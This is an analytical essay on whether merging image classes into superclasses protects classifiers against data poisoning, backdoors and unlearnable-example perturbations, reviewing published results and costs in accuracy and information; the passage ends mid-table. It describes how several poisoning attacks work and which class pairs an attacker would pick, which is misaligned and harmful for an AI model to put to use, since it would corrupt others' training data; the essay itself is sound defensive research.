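Ma and colleagues also tried to defend the superclass directly. They trained one network on superclass labels and a separate network on the fine classes within each superclass, then multiplied the probabilities. When they also trained these networks on attacked images, the design lowered the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 28.0% to about 20.5%. On CIFAR-100, against the strongest version of the attack, the rate fell only from 76.0% to 75.6%. That difference of four images in 1,000 hardly supports the paper's description of the improvement as significant.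 Without training on attacked images, an attack aimed at the superclass network succeeded every time, so learning from merged labels does not by itself make a network resist images altered at test time.

Another of their experiments shows that testing a grouping only against an untargeted attack can be misleading. They added a second term to the training loss that penalised probability placed outside the right superclass. Under the untargeted attack, the share of CIFAR-10 images kept in the right superclass rose from 84.11% to 87.4%. But the success rate of the attack that tried every outside class also rose, from 22.56% to 77.66%.

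All of this happened after training, but there is also some evidence from poisoned labels. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated Jha and colleagues' label-only backdoor on CIFAR-10 with 1,500 flipped labels, or 3% of the training set. A network trained on clean labels classified 6.1% of test dogs carrying the trigger as cats, but only 0.1% of test trucks carrying it as deer. After poisoning, the attack succeeded 94.7% of the time from dog to cat and 99.7% from truck to deer, so the rarity of the natural mistake gave no protection.

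These success rates show that a backdoor can link classes that a clean network almost never confuses. They don't show that unrelated classes are easier to attack, because Dey and Islam tested only four pairs and took the truck-to-deer labels from the original work. *MetaPoison* (2020) similarly found that clean-label attacks on single test images could succeed for every pair of classes in CIFAR-10.

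Dey and Islam did not merge any labels, but their counts give a rough idea of what merging the classes into animals and vehicles would have done. In the dog-to-cat attack, 1,416 of the 1,500 flipped labels belonged to dogs and 1,499 of the new labels were "cat". At least 1,415 of the flips (94%) must therefore have relabelled a dog as a cat, and merging would have corrected them. In the truck-to-deer attack, 1,297 of the 1,500 flipped labels belonged to trucks and 1,209 of the new labels were "deer", so at least 1,006 trucks (67% of the flips) would still have had an animal's label after merging.

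An attacker may still choose a related class because the false labels are harder to spot. Dey and Islam counted how many images of each class could be given another class's label and still match the labels of at least half of the 20 most similar images in the dataset. No truck images met this test when relabelled as deer. The highest count among the 90 possible pairings was for dogs relabelled as cats, at 265 out of 5,000. An attacker who expects the owner to run this kind of check would therefore do better with cats and dogs, where merging would correct the labels. If the owner does not check, the attacker does not have this reason to choose a related class.

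## Does merging help when the labels are right and the images have been altered?

Clean-label poisoning alters only the pixels, so there are no false labels for merging to correct. Merging can still help because some altered images cause a network to confuse two classes, and that confusion does no harm if the owner has merged the two into one superclass.

### Training images that imitate another class

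Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, used a test-time attack to alter training images. The attacker needs clean data, on which they train a "crafting network" with final parameters θ*. They give each class y a partner class h(y), with no two classes sharing a partner, and then look for small pixel changes δᵢ that minimise

Σ L( xᵢ + δᵢ, h(yᵢ), θ* )

The sum falls as the crafting network assigns a higher probability to the partner class for each altered image. If the partner of "dog" is "cat", the crafting network ends up classifying every dog in the training set as a cat. The images are still labelled "dog", and a person still sees a dog because no pixel may change by more than 8 levels out of 255.

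The owner then trains a new network on these images. The attacker doesn't need to know its architecture. The new network learns to associate the cat features in the pictures labelled "dog" with that label, so it classifies unaltered cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the new network's errors on clean images with the crafting network's predictions on the altered ones. The two networks confused the same pairs of classes.

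The table shows how accurately ResNet-18, a common image network, classifies clean test images after training on altered ones. The untargeted attack has no partner classes and only makes the true class less likely.

| Dataset | Largest pixel change | Untargeted | With partner classes | Trained on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 levels | 40.14% | 23.79% | 94.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 6.25% | 7.25% | 94.56% |
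| ImageNet | 4 levels | 45.07% | 3.57% | 66.56% |
| ImageNet | 8 levels | 36.63% | 1.45% | 66.56% |

Fowl and colleagues call the version with partners class-targeted, although it damages every class. On ImageNet it does far more harm than the untargeted version. They suggest that an untargeted attack pushes images towards a small number of the 1,000 classes, so the borrowed features do little to predict the label and the network does not use them. With fixed partners, the same borrowed features always come with the same label.

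The CIFAR-10 results at 8 levels are below the 10% expected from guessing, which suggests that the network learned wrong associations rather than just failed to learn. Random noise of the same size lowered accuracy only to 90.52%. After the untargeted attack, the network correctly classified 99.99% of the altered training images but only 6.16% of the unaltered versions.

### What merging would do to these images

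To the new network, a leopard altered to resemble a lion is much like a picture of a lion mislabelled "leopard". The condition for merging to help is therefore the same as for false labels, with the imitated class in place of the true one:

g(h(y)) = g(y)

If the attacker makes leopards resemble lions, merging gives the altered leopards the label "large carnivores", so the network correctly links lion features with large carnivores. If the attacker makes them resemble rabbits instead, the network links rabbit features with large carnivores and will tend to put clean rabbits in the wrong superclass.

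How much merging helps depends heavily on the choice of partners, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the network always makes the mistake it was taught, so its accuracy on the fine classes is zero. If every partner is in the same superclass, merging raises superclass accuracy to 100%. If partners are random, superclass accuracy is only the chance that a random wrong class falls in the right superclass, which is about 4% for CIFAR-100 and 47% for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is lower than the 60% a model would get by always answering "animal".

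Nobody appears to have run this test, but another experiment by Fowl and colleagues supports the reasoning. They gave each altered image the label that the crafting network assigned to it, so a dog altered to resemble a cat was labelled "cat". Accuracy on clean images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. The features added by the alterations were evidently useful for classifying clean images once the labels matched them.

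An owner can't normally use this trick, because it requires the crafting network, which requires the clean data, while merging requires neither. When both partners are in the same superclass, the merged label fits both the visible dog and the hidden cat features, whereas the labels in the relabelling experiment were wrong for the visible content. Merging might therefore do better than the 75.69% reached by relabelling, although accuracy on a few superclasses is not directly comparable with accuracy on ten classes.

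Merging would still protect less against altered images than against false labels, because it leaves the altered pixels in place. The network may learn superclasses from faint features that are less reliable on ordinary photographs.

Most of these results also assume that the attacker can alter the whole training set. When Fowl and colleagues left 20% of CIFAR-10 clean and altered the rest, accuracy was 88.23%, compared with 87.90% for a network trained on the clean 20% alone, so adding the altered images barely changed accuracy. An attacker who can alter only a random part of the data would gain little from this method.

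Altering every image of a few chosen classes is much more effective. In a face recognition test, where each person is a class, Fowl and colleagues altered only the photographs of the people they wanted to protect. Accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%.

Merging could help in that situation even if the partner is in another superclass. Suppose an attacker alters all 500 training leopards in CIFAR-100 to resemble rabbits and leaves the other classes alone. With fine labels, the network never sees a normal leopard labelled "leopard". With merged labels, it sees 2,000 normal bears, lions, tigers and wolves labelled "large carnivores", and these look more like a clean leopard than most other classes do. The 500 normal rabbits would also counteract the false link between rabbit features and large carnivores. This is a guess about how the network would generalise, and it would be easy to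 test.

Merging may not be the best defence against these images in any case. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on data altered by Fowl and colleagues' method, while adding fresh attacks on the images during training. Allowing these attacks to change each pixel by just one level out of 255 raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 22.51% to 92.16%, and the network kept all ten classes. (The starting figure is well above the 6–7% in the original paper, so Fang and colleagues may have tested a weaker copy of the attack.)

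### Patterns that give away the label

Not all altered images imitate another class. The method that introduced the term "unlearnable examples", from a 2021 paper by Huang and others, makes the training images too easy. It looks for pixel changes that lower the training loss on the true labels:

minimise Σ L( xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ, θ ) over both δ and θ

The result, called error-minimising noise, is a faint pattern that reveals the label. A network can fit the training set by recognising the pattern, without learning what a leopard looks like. It then does badly on clean test images because they don't carry the pattern. In Fowl and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 19.85%.

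The people who develop these methods usually see them as data protection. For example, a social network might alter its users' photographs so that nobody else can train on them. For the person training the model, the effect is the same as an attack.

Merging has no obvious way to stop this kind of alteration from working. If each fine class has its own pattern, each pattern also belongs to exactly one superclass. After merging, the leopard and lion patterns both indicate "large carnivores", so a network can still get every training label right from the patterns alone. It has to learn that five patterns share a label, which is probably not much harder than learning one pattern for each of 100 labels.

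Whether merging helps depends on whether the altered image imitates a real class or carries an artificial pattern. If it imitates a real class, the model learns to associate that class's features with the wrong label, and merging the two classes can make the association correct. An artificial pattern isn't evidence of how any class looks, so associating it with a label is still a mistake when the label is broader.

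### When the trainer uses different labels

Most of these methods assume that the person altering the images knows which labels the trainer will use. In *Unlearnable Clusters*, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when that assumption fails, for example because one person labels a photograph "cat" and another labels it "animal". Their main experiment changed the labels in a way other than merging, so it doesn't test merging directly.

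They applied five older methods, including Fowl and colleagues' method and error-minimising noise, to six datasets. One was Pets, which has photographs of 37 breeds of cat and dog. They altered the photographs using labels predicted by a network trained on ImageNet, rather than the breed labels. They then trained new networks on the altered photographs with the original breed labels.

With these mismatched labels, ResNet-18 was right on 50.86–54.70% of clean Pets images, compared with 62.31% after training on unaltered images, so most of the damage had disappeared. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar dependence on labels, with alterations designed for ordinary training losing almost all their effect when the trainer learned features without labels. Li, Cai and colleagues likewise argue in *Versatile Transferable Unlearnable Example Generator*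 that most existing methods are closely tied to a particular training set and lose much of their effect on new data or tasks.

However, replacing ImageNet labels with breed labels differs from merging. The network may assign different ImageNet labels to two photographs of one breed, and the same label to photographs of two breeds, so a pattern based on those labels does not reliably predict the breed. After merging, every pattern still perfectly predicts the superclass. The failure of the older methods here is therefore not evidence that merging would defeat them.

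The older methods sometimes worked even with mismatched labels. Zhang and colleagues also uploaded altered photographs from a dataset of cars to two commercial training services. On Baidu's PaddlePaddle, the older methods cut accuracy from 83.74% to 41.88–47.59%. On Microsoft's Azure, accuracy fell only from 48.45% to 39.47–44.06%. Neither service disclosed how it trained its models, so it is hard to say why the results differed so much.

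### Altering clusters instead of classes

Zhang and colleagues' own method does not use the trainer's labels at all. It has four steps:

1. Run every clean image through an existing network and record its internal features. One version uses a network trained on ImageNet, and the other uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions.
2. Divide the images into ten clusters with K-means, a standard procedure that puts images with similar features together and calculates the centre of each cluster.
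3. For each cluster, train a small generator network to produce a single perturbation that moves the features of all its images towards the centre of the next cluster. The last cluster moves towards the first.
4. Add that perturbation to every image in the cluster.

With f(x) for the features of image x, μᵢ for the centre of cluster i and d for a measure of distance, the third step finds the perturbation δᵢ that minimises

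Σ d( f(x + δᵢ), μᵢ₊₁ ), summed over the images in cluster i

A pixel may change by up to 16 levels out of 255, twice the limit in Fowl and colleagues' main tests. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images. Zhang and colleagues made the older alterations with mismatched labels throughout, as described above.

| Dataset | Unaltered images | Five older methods | Clusters, ImageNet network | Clusters, CLIP |
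|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets (37 classes) | 62.31% | 50.86–54.70% | 12.21% | 4.69% |
| Food (dishes) | 78.97% | 73.13–75.47% | 55.29% | 19.07% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 43.08% | 34.41–38.51% | 20.38% | 3.89% |
| ImageNet (first 100 classes) | 77.76% | 55.12–74.69% | 54.80% | 39.78% |

On Pets, the CLIP version lowered accuracy close to the 2.7% expected from random guessing. The method was much less effective on ImageNet, where the version without CLIP hardly improved on the best older method.

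In a second experiment, which comes closer to merging, Zhang and colleagues relabelled the 37 Pets classes as between 5 and 36 new classes. They used BERT, a language model, to convert the class names into numerical representations, then grouped classes with similar representations. All photographs of a breed received the same new label, so this is label coarsening in the strict sense. They report that both versions of the cluster method kept accuracy close to random guessing at every number of classes.

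This is the most direct evidence available on merging and altered images, and it goes against merging. But the experiment grouped breeds by the similarity of their names, and breeds with similar names don't necessarily look alike. If the perturbation makes one cluster of dogs resemble another, a model that only has to separate dogs from cats might still do well. The experiment stopped at five groups and did not test the division into dogs and cats.

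The network trained on altered Pets images correctly classified over 60% of test images that carried the perturbations, nearly as good as a normal network on normal images. Ten perturbations alone can't identify 37 breeds, so the network must also have learned something about the animals. It seems to have learned how each breed looks with the perturbation added, and could not apply this to ordinary photographs. Changing the labels doesn't remove that mismatch between training and test images, which helps to explain why new labels did so little.

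The damage is also limited to the altered classes. When Zhang and colleagues left some Pets classes clean, accuracy was about the same as if they had discarded the altered classes. An attacker could therefore use the method against a few classes, but would need access to most of the images in those classes.

### Networks that have already been trained

All the networks that Fowl and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet started from random parameters, as did those in the tables by Zhang and colleagues. In practice, people often fine-tune a network, which means they take one already trained on a large dataset and continue training it on their own images. Such a network has useful features for recognising animals before it sees any altered image.

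Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Priors Backfire* that starting from a pretrained network defeats many unlearnable examples. They compared random starting parameters with a network pretrained on ImageNet, and also introduced BAIT, a method designed to withstand pretraining. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images. For comparison, fine-tuning the pretrained network on unaltered images gave 84.10%.

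| Method used to alter the images | Random start | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| Ren and colleagues' method | 10.67% | 82.72% |
| Game Unlearnable Example | 13.25% | 23.17% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% |

Ren and colleagues' alterations became almost harmless, while Game Unlearnable Example, a method based on game theory, kept most of its effect. As Li and colleagues replaced more and more of the pretrained layers with random ones, accuracy on error-minimising noise steadily fell. This suggests that the pretrained features let the network learn the link between an animal and its label instead of relying on the pattern.

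BAIT makes patterns strong enough to override those features by alternating between two steps. It first trains a pretrained network on images that carry their own class's pattern and their true label, as a real user would. It then adds another class's pattern to an image and adjusts that pattern until the network predicts that class. For example, the network should label a lion with the rabbit pattern "rabbit". The published images carry only their own class's pattern, so their labels still look right.

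The choice of the other class matters here. BAIT first uses the class that the network most easily confuses with the true one, then random classes, and finally the least similar class. On CIFAR-100, the first stage alone left accuracy at 35.75%. Adding the second lowered it to 23.94%, and all three gave 20.77%. (Li and colleagues normally train each stage for 30 epochs, or passes through the data, so some of the gain may come from longer training.)

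Merging relies on the model confusing related classes with each other, but BAIT's patterns are trained to override the image even when the classes look nothing alike. Each pattern also belongs to a single superclass after merging, so there is little reason to expect merging to weaken BAIT, though Li and colleagues did not try it.

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, studied fine-tuning with the early layers frozen at their pretrained values. On CIFAR-10 images altered with error-minimising noise, networks reached 18.47% accuracy when trained from random weights and 65.19% when they used layers pretrained on ImageNet. The recovery was large but incomplete, since networks trained on unaltered images scored above 90% with every combination of frozen layers tested.

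The early layers mattered most. With one older method, freezing the first two of the network's four blocks gave 79.27%, while freezing the last two gave 12.41%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a kind of filtering. Natural images have most of their energy in broad shapes and gradual changes of brightness, and pretrained early layers respond mainly to those. Unlearnable patterns have relatively more energy in fine detail, so less of it reaches the later layers.

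As with BAIT, the finding led to a stronger attack. Wang and colleagues designed perturbations that affect the early layers in a similar way to natural image content, and these held accuracy to 32.96% in the same test. Designing the perturbations for a particular pretrained network was less reliable. This held accuracy to around 28% when the trainer used exactly that network, but accuracy rose to 45% or more with other pretrained parameters.

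An owner who fine-tunes a pretrained network therefore has some protection against older unlearnable examples, whether or not they merge classes. Neither Li and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues included the class-targeted images of Fowl and colleagues or the cluster method in their main comparisons. Those images imitate real features of other classes or clusters, which a pretrained network may readily recognise, so the results for artificial patterns may not apply to them.

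## What is lost, and which classes should be merged?

Merging makes the model's predictions less specific even when nobody attacks. If leopards and lions are merged, for example, the model can no longer tell them apart. The size of this loss depends on how many classes go into each group, and some classes are more important to keep apart than others.

### Measuring the loss in bits

Label resolution is how finely a label set distinguishes images. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If K classes are equally common, each label carries log₂ K bits. CIFAR-100's fine labels therefore carry log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits each, and its superclass labels carry log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits. Merging the fine classes into superclasses removes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, or 35% of the original information, because the label no longer identifies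 which of the five classes in a superclass an image belongs to.

If some classes are more common than others, the average information in a label is

H = −Σ πᵢ · log₂ πᵢ

where πᵢ is again the share of class i in the dataset. The loss from merging is H for the fine labels minus H for the merged ones.

An owner worried only about the large carnivores can merge those five classes and leave the other 95 unchanged. The group holds 5% of the images, so the average loss is 0.05 × 2.32 ≈ 0.12 bits per label.

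### Why higher accuracy is not a gain by itself

Accuracy usually rises after merging because the task is easier. Suppose a network classifies 70% of CIFAR-100 images correctly and a third of its errors fall within the right superclass, which is about the rate Ma and colleagues measured on ordinary images. Scoring the same predictions by superclass raises accuracy to 80% without any change to the network. The accuracy of random guessing also rises, from 1% to 5%.

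A fair comparison needs a second measure, for how specific the answers are. Deng, Krause and colleagues (2012), in *Hedging Your Bets*, studied classifiers that can answer at any level of a hierarchy, so that a kangaroo may get the label "kangaroo", "mammal", "animal" or "entity". All four answers are correct, which means that a classifier can reach 100% accuracy by always answering "entity". To penalise this, the paper gives each correct answer v a reward in bits:

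r(v) = log₂ K − log₂ (number of fine classes included in v)

A wrong answer earns no reward, and neither does "entity", because it includes all K classes. The average reward is the amount of correct information the classifier gives per image. The table applies this measure to invented classifiers for CIFAR-100.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Correct information per image |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "entity" | 100% | 0 bits |
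| 20 superclasses | 90% | 3.89 bits |
| 100 fine classes | 75% | 4.98 bits |
| 100 fine classes, poisoned so that every leopard gets the answer "lion" | 74.25% | 4.93 bits |

The merged classifier has the highest accuracy of the three useful ones and gives the least information. For it to come out ahead, the accuracy of the fine classifier would have to fall below 65% of its own, or 58.5% in this example. An attack on one class in 100 cannot do that. An owner who cared only about average information would therefore never merge classes to protect one of them. The case for merging depends on some errors doing much more harm than others, which a count of bits ignores. (The method in Deng and colleagues also works with other rewards, so an owner could give more weight to the distinctions that matter.)

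The reward also treats all wrong answers alike. *Hierarchical classification at multiple operating points* (Valmadre, 2022) gives partial credit using recall and precision. Recall is the share of the true label's information that the answer contains, and precision is the share of the answer's information that is correct. For a leopard, the answers "lion" and "large carnivores" both have a recall of 65%, because both place the animal in its superclass. But "large carnivores" has a precision of 100% and "lion" only 65%, because "lion" adds a false detail. An attack within a superclass makes the model add this kind of false detail, and merging the classes prevents it.

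### Choosing the level image by image

Deng and colleagues did not merge classes permanently. They trained ordinary classifiers on the fine classes, summed the probabilities for each broader class, and picked the answer v with the largest value of

(r(v) + λ) · P(v | x)

The number λ controls how much the classifier favours accuracy over specific answers. When λ is zero, the classifier maximises expected information. As λ grows, its answers become broader and more often correct. The method searches for the smallest λ that reaches the accuracy the owner asks for.

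On 1,000 ImageNet classes, the ordinary classifier had 41.5% accuracy and therefore gave the same percentage of the maximum information. With λ at zero, accuracy rose to 70.5%, but information rose only to 42.3%. With a 90% accuracy target, the classifier gave a fine class for 28% of images, an intermediate class for 55% and "entity" for 17%. These were linear classifiers from 2012, and a modern network would need to give broad answers far less often.

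This approach keeps detail where the classifier is confident, whereas merging removes it everywhere. However, it protects less against poisoning because the false fine labels still enter training. With λ at zero on CIFAR-100, the rule selects the superclass over a fine class inside it when the most probable fine class has less than 65% of the superclass's probability. A poisoned model that split its probability about evenly between "leopard" and "lion" would therefore output "large carnivores", but one that gave "lion" a 90% probability would output "lion".

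### Merging before training can also cost accuracy

The calculations so far assume that a merged model is at least as good at recognising superclasses as a fine-grained one. Valmadre found that it was worse on iNat21-Mini, an unpoisoned dataset with 50 photographs of each of 10,000 species in a seven-level biological hierarchy. He trained the same kind of network on the labels of one level at a time, then compared the networks at the broader levels.

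| Level tested (7 is species) | Trained on that level's labels | Trained on species labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.7% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 60.7% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 50.6% | 59.8% |
| 6 | 44.6% | 49.2% |

The network that learned species was better at every level, including the one just above species. Valmadre's explanation is that broad classes can be very diverse, so a network learns them better as a union of narrow classes.

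Relabelling before training would therefore have lowered accuracy on this dataset's broad classes by 5 to 10 points, as well as losing the finer detail, although it is otherwise the safest way to merge. Nobody seems to have measured how many false labels would cancel the advantage of fine-grained training.

### Subclasses that fail unnoticed

A merged model can also do badly on one of the classes inside a group without the owner finding out. If a model labels every leopard a small mammal but classifies everything else correctly, its accuracy on large carnivores is still 80%. The owner would see the zero score for leopards only if the test set kept its fine labels.

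In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) describe the same problem in hospital data, where labels are often broad from the start. They examined a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Its AUC, the chance that it gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain and 0.77 for those who didn't. A chest drain is the usual treatment, so the model was worst at finding untreated patients, who are in the most danger. Patients with drains made up 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set, so the overall AUC mostly reflected the model's performance on them.

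In the same paper, a model for detecting hip fractures found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, so the lower detection rate for them hardly affected the overall rate.

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, measure the problem by the accuracy on the worst subclass:

min over c of Pr[ f(x) = g(c) | y = c ]

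Here f(x) is the superclass the model predicts, and c runs over the fine classes. They give two reasons why the model may do badly on a subclass. The subclass may look more like another superclass, or it may be so rare that training for average accuracy gives it little weight.

Their method, George, tries to find and fix such subclasses without any fine labels. It has three steps:

1. Train a network on the superclass labels as usual.
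2. Within each superclass, cluster the images by the network's internal features, and treat each cluster as an estimated subclass.
3. Train a new network to minimise the loss on whichever cluster is currently doing worst, instead of the average loss.

The table compares it with standard training on three datasets. In Waterbirds, the model classifies birds as land birds or water birds, and the rare subclasses are land birds photographed against water and water birds photographed against land. In CelebA, the model predicts whether a person is blond, and only 6% of the blond faces are male. In U-MNIST, the ten handwritten digits are grouped into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, and 95% of the 8s are missing.

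| Dataset | Standard, overall | Standard, worst subclass | George, overall | George, worst subclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 63.3% | 95.7% | 76.2% |
| CelebA | 95.7% | 40.3% | 94.6% | 53.7% |
| U-MNIST | 98.7% | 93.9% | 98.1% | 95.7% |

U-MNIST, the closest of the three to label coarsening, has the smallest gap, at about 5 points. The gaps in the other two are much larger because some subclasses are rare and carry misleading clues. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in every class, so rarity can't cause a gap there, although some classes may still look unlike the rest of their superclass.

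There is some evidence that a careless grouping can make the merged classes harder to learn. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) trained a network on the 20 CIFAR-100 superclasses and identified the fine class in each on which the network did worst. These classes included bear, mushroom, shark, bus and streetcar, all of which have questionable places in the official grouping.

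An owner can use George's clusters to find a weak subclass, but they may understate the problem. On CelebA, the standard model's accuracy was 56.7% on its worst cluster but 40.3% on its worst real subclass. Poisoned data could add another problem. If an attacker labelled 50 leopard images "small mammals", they could form their own high-loss cluster, and the third step would then push the new network to fit them. Sohoni and colleagues did not test this, but it is a good reason to inspect the clusters before training on them.

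An owner who merges classes deliberately has a simpler remedy, because the fine labels already exist. They can coarsen the training labels, keep the fine labels on the test set, and report superclass accuracy separately for each fine class. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues recommend a similar method for medical data, in which a specialist labels the subclasses on the test set only. Somebody has to check the test labels by hand, because an attacker who reached the training data may have reached them too. Checking a few thousand test images is still much less work than checking the whole training set.

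### Grouping by meaning

The easiest way to choose a grouping is to take one from a dictionary or a scientific classification. ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, so they already have a hierarchy. But that hierarchy is a poor guide to which images look alike.

Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, needed groups of similar classes to separate minor mistakes from serious ones. They call WordNet positions "fundamentally unsuitable" for this because similar classes are often far apart in the hierarchy while very different ones are close together.

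Other researchers have had the same problem. *BREEDS* (2020) points out that a superclass such as "covering" contains both window shades and pyjamas, which have little in common visually. "Covering" also shares 49 ImageNet classes with "commodity", so a grouping that puts each class in exactly one group can't use both. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) found plain errors in WordNet, which files the indigo bunting under finches, although it belongs to the cardinal family, and places "tusker" directly under mammals, several levels above the elephants. *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition* (2025) rebuilt the hierarchy into three consistent levels and kept only 505 of the 1,000 classes.

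### Grouping by appearance or by measured confusion

Peychev and colleagues instead went through all 1,000 classes by hand and grouped those that an untrained person could reasonably confuse. This gave 161 superclasses, with a median of four classes each, and left 74 classes ungrouped. One superclass contains both sharks and aquatic mammals, which a biological classification would separate.

They used these groups to sort the errors of 962 trained models. After discounting answers that were arguably correct, they found that confusions within a group explained up to 88% of a model's errors on organisms and up to 50% on man-made objects. By comparison, only about a third of errors stay inside CIFAR-100's official superclasses, though this comparison is rough because the datasets and models differ and the 88% and 50% are the highest figures among many models. These figures also measure test-time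 errors, not poisoned labels.

An owner could not use the 161 groups as they stand, because some of them overlap. The green snake, for example, is in a group of snakes and in a group of green snakes and lizards. This overlap is harmless when the groups are used to sort errors, but an owner merging classes must decide where the green snake goes. The groups also depend on the judgement of a few people, as Peychev and colleagues acknowledge.

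A less subjective method is to measure which classes a trained network confuses. Let Cᵢⱼ be the number of test images of class i that the network labels j. The owner then looks for the grouping g that captures the most confusions:

maximise Σ Cᵢⱼ, summed over all i ≠ j for which g(i) = g(j)

The owner must also limit the size of the groups, or all the classes would end up in one group. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) used a confusion matrix to find faults in ImageNet's hierarchy. These included two groups of fruit that networks often confused but that sat in separate branches, and identical classes with different names, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Such problems affected about 5% of the classes. Merging identical classes loses nothing useful, since no user needs to tell them apart.

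The owner should measure confusion between classes with a network trained on trusted data, because poisoned data could distort the grouping. Even then, confusion predicts accidental errors better than errors caused by an attack.

### Grouping by harm

None of these methods considers what the labels are for. An owner can include this by putting two numbers on every pair of classes. Let R(i, j) be the harm they expect from false labels between i and j if the two stay separate, and V(i, j) the value to users of telling them apart. The best grouping then minimises

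Σ R(i, j) over pairs in different groups + Σ V(i, j) over pairs in the same group

Merging two classes is worthwhile when R is larger than V, although a group of three or more also merges every other pair inside it. The numbers will be rough estimates, and the formula assumes that the total harm is the sum of the individual harms, but to use it the owner has to consider both what merging gains and what it loses.

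The following example uses six real ImageNet classes and invented numbers. A reptile rescue centre trains a classifier on 100 photographs of each class, so that staff know how to handle new arrivals. The green mamba and the diamondback rattlesnake are venomous. The green snake, king snake, green lizard and alligator lizard are harmless. Forty of the 600 training labels are false.

| What the photograph shows | False label | Images |
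|---|---|---|
| Green mamba | Green snake | 20 |
| Diamondback | King snake | 8 |
| Green snake | Green mamba | 5 |
| Green lizard | Green snake | 4 |
| Alligator lizard | Green lizard | 3 |

Six classes make 15 pairs, and the staff do not need all of them equally.

| Distinction | Pairs | Why the staff need it |
|---|---|---|
| One venomous and one harmless animal | 8 | To handle the animal safely |
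| The two venomous snakes | 1 | To choose an antivenom after a bite |
| Two harmless animals | 6 | For housing and records |

A grouping by appearance puts the green mamba, green snake and green lizard together and the other three animals together, as two of Peychev and colleagues' groups do. A grouping by danger puts the two venomous snakes together and the four harmless animals together. The last row of the table merges only the green mamba and the green snake.

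| Grouping | False labels corrected | Venomous–harmless pairs lost | Other pairs lost | Bits per label (2.58 before merging) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By appearance | 37 of 40 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 1.00 |
| By danger | 7 of 40 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 7 | 0.92 |
| Green mamba and green snake only | 25 of 40 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 7 | 2.25 |

Grouping by appearance corrects nearly all the false labels, but each of its two groups then contains one venomous and two harmless animals, so the staff cannot tell from either group whether an animal is dangerous. Grouping by danger gives them that information but leaves 33 false labels, including all 20 green mambas labelled as green snakes. The two groupings keep almost the same number of bits, so that measure reveals little about how useful a grouping is.

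Merging only the green mamba and the green snake corrects most of the false labels and keeps most of the information. The only distinction lost is the one between those two classes, but it is the one the staff most need to make.

### The pair most worth attacking

This conflict extends beyond the example. An attacker who wants to do harm looks for two classes that people treat very differently, and users need to distinguish them for the same reason. If the classes also look alike, the pair is more attractive to the attacker because false labels are harder to notice, and users depend more on the classifier because they can't easily see the difference themselves. In the formula, R and V therefore tend to be large for the same pairs. Merging two classes of harmless lizards would lose little, but few attackers would target them.

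Whether merging helps with a dangerous pair depends on what people do with the broader answer. If the staff treat every "green mamba or green snake" as venomous, the false labels can no longer lead anyone to pick up a mamba, though staff will sometimes be more careful than necessary with green snakes. If they assume the animal is harmless because most arrivals are, merging leads to the mistake the attacker wanted. And if somebody has been bitten and a doctor must decide whether to give antivenom, there may be no cautious default. The owner then has to keep the two classes separate and protect their labels another way, or have an expert look at the animal.

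## Can the fine labels be recovered without bringing the poison back?

Merging CIFAR-100's classes into its superclasses removes 2.32 bits of information from each label, which an owner may want to recover. One way is to have the merged model predict the superclass and a second model predict the fine class within it. Whether this is safe depends on where the second model's labels come from.

### Two models in sequence

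Every fine class c belongs to one superclass g(c), so its probability for an image x splits exactly into two factors:

P( c | x ) = P( g(c) | x ) · P( c | x, g(c) )

A model trained on merged labels estimates the probability of each superclass. A separate specialist model for each superclass, trained only on that superclass's images, estimates the probability of each fine label within it. If the first model gives an image a probability of 0.9 for large carnivores and the large-carnivore specialist gives 0.7 for leopard, the probability of "leopard" is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

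In the earlier example, an attacker labels 50 of the 500 training leopards "lion". Merging corrects these labels, so the attack does not affect the first model. But if the large-carnivore specialist trains on the original fine labels, its 2,500 images include the 50 mislabelled leopards. One leopard in ten is still labelled "lion", just as in an ordinary model with 100 classes, so there is no particular reason to expect the specialist to resist the attack any better. The design guarantees only that these labels cannot make the system classify a leopard as something other than a large carnivore.

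If the false label is "rabbit", the damage is in the first model instead. The 50 mislabelled leopards go to the small-mammal specialist's training set, so the large-carnivore specialist trains only on the 450 correctly labelled ones and is clean. But the first model has learned from 50 wrong superclass labels and may not pass a leopard image to the large-carnivore specialist.

*What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?* (Wen, Lekkala and colleagues, 2022) built a two-stage system on clean data. It grouped 253 ImageNet classes into 10 superclasses, such as birds, dogs and trucks, and trained ResNet-18 networks for each task.

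| System | Task | Accuracy |
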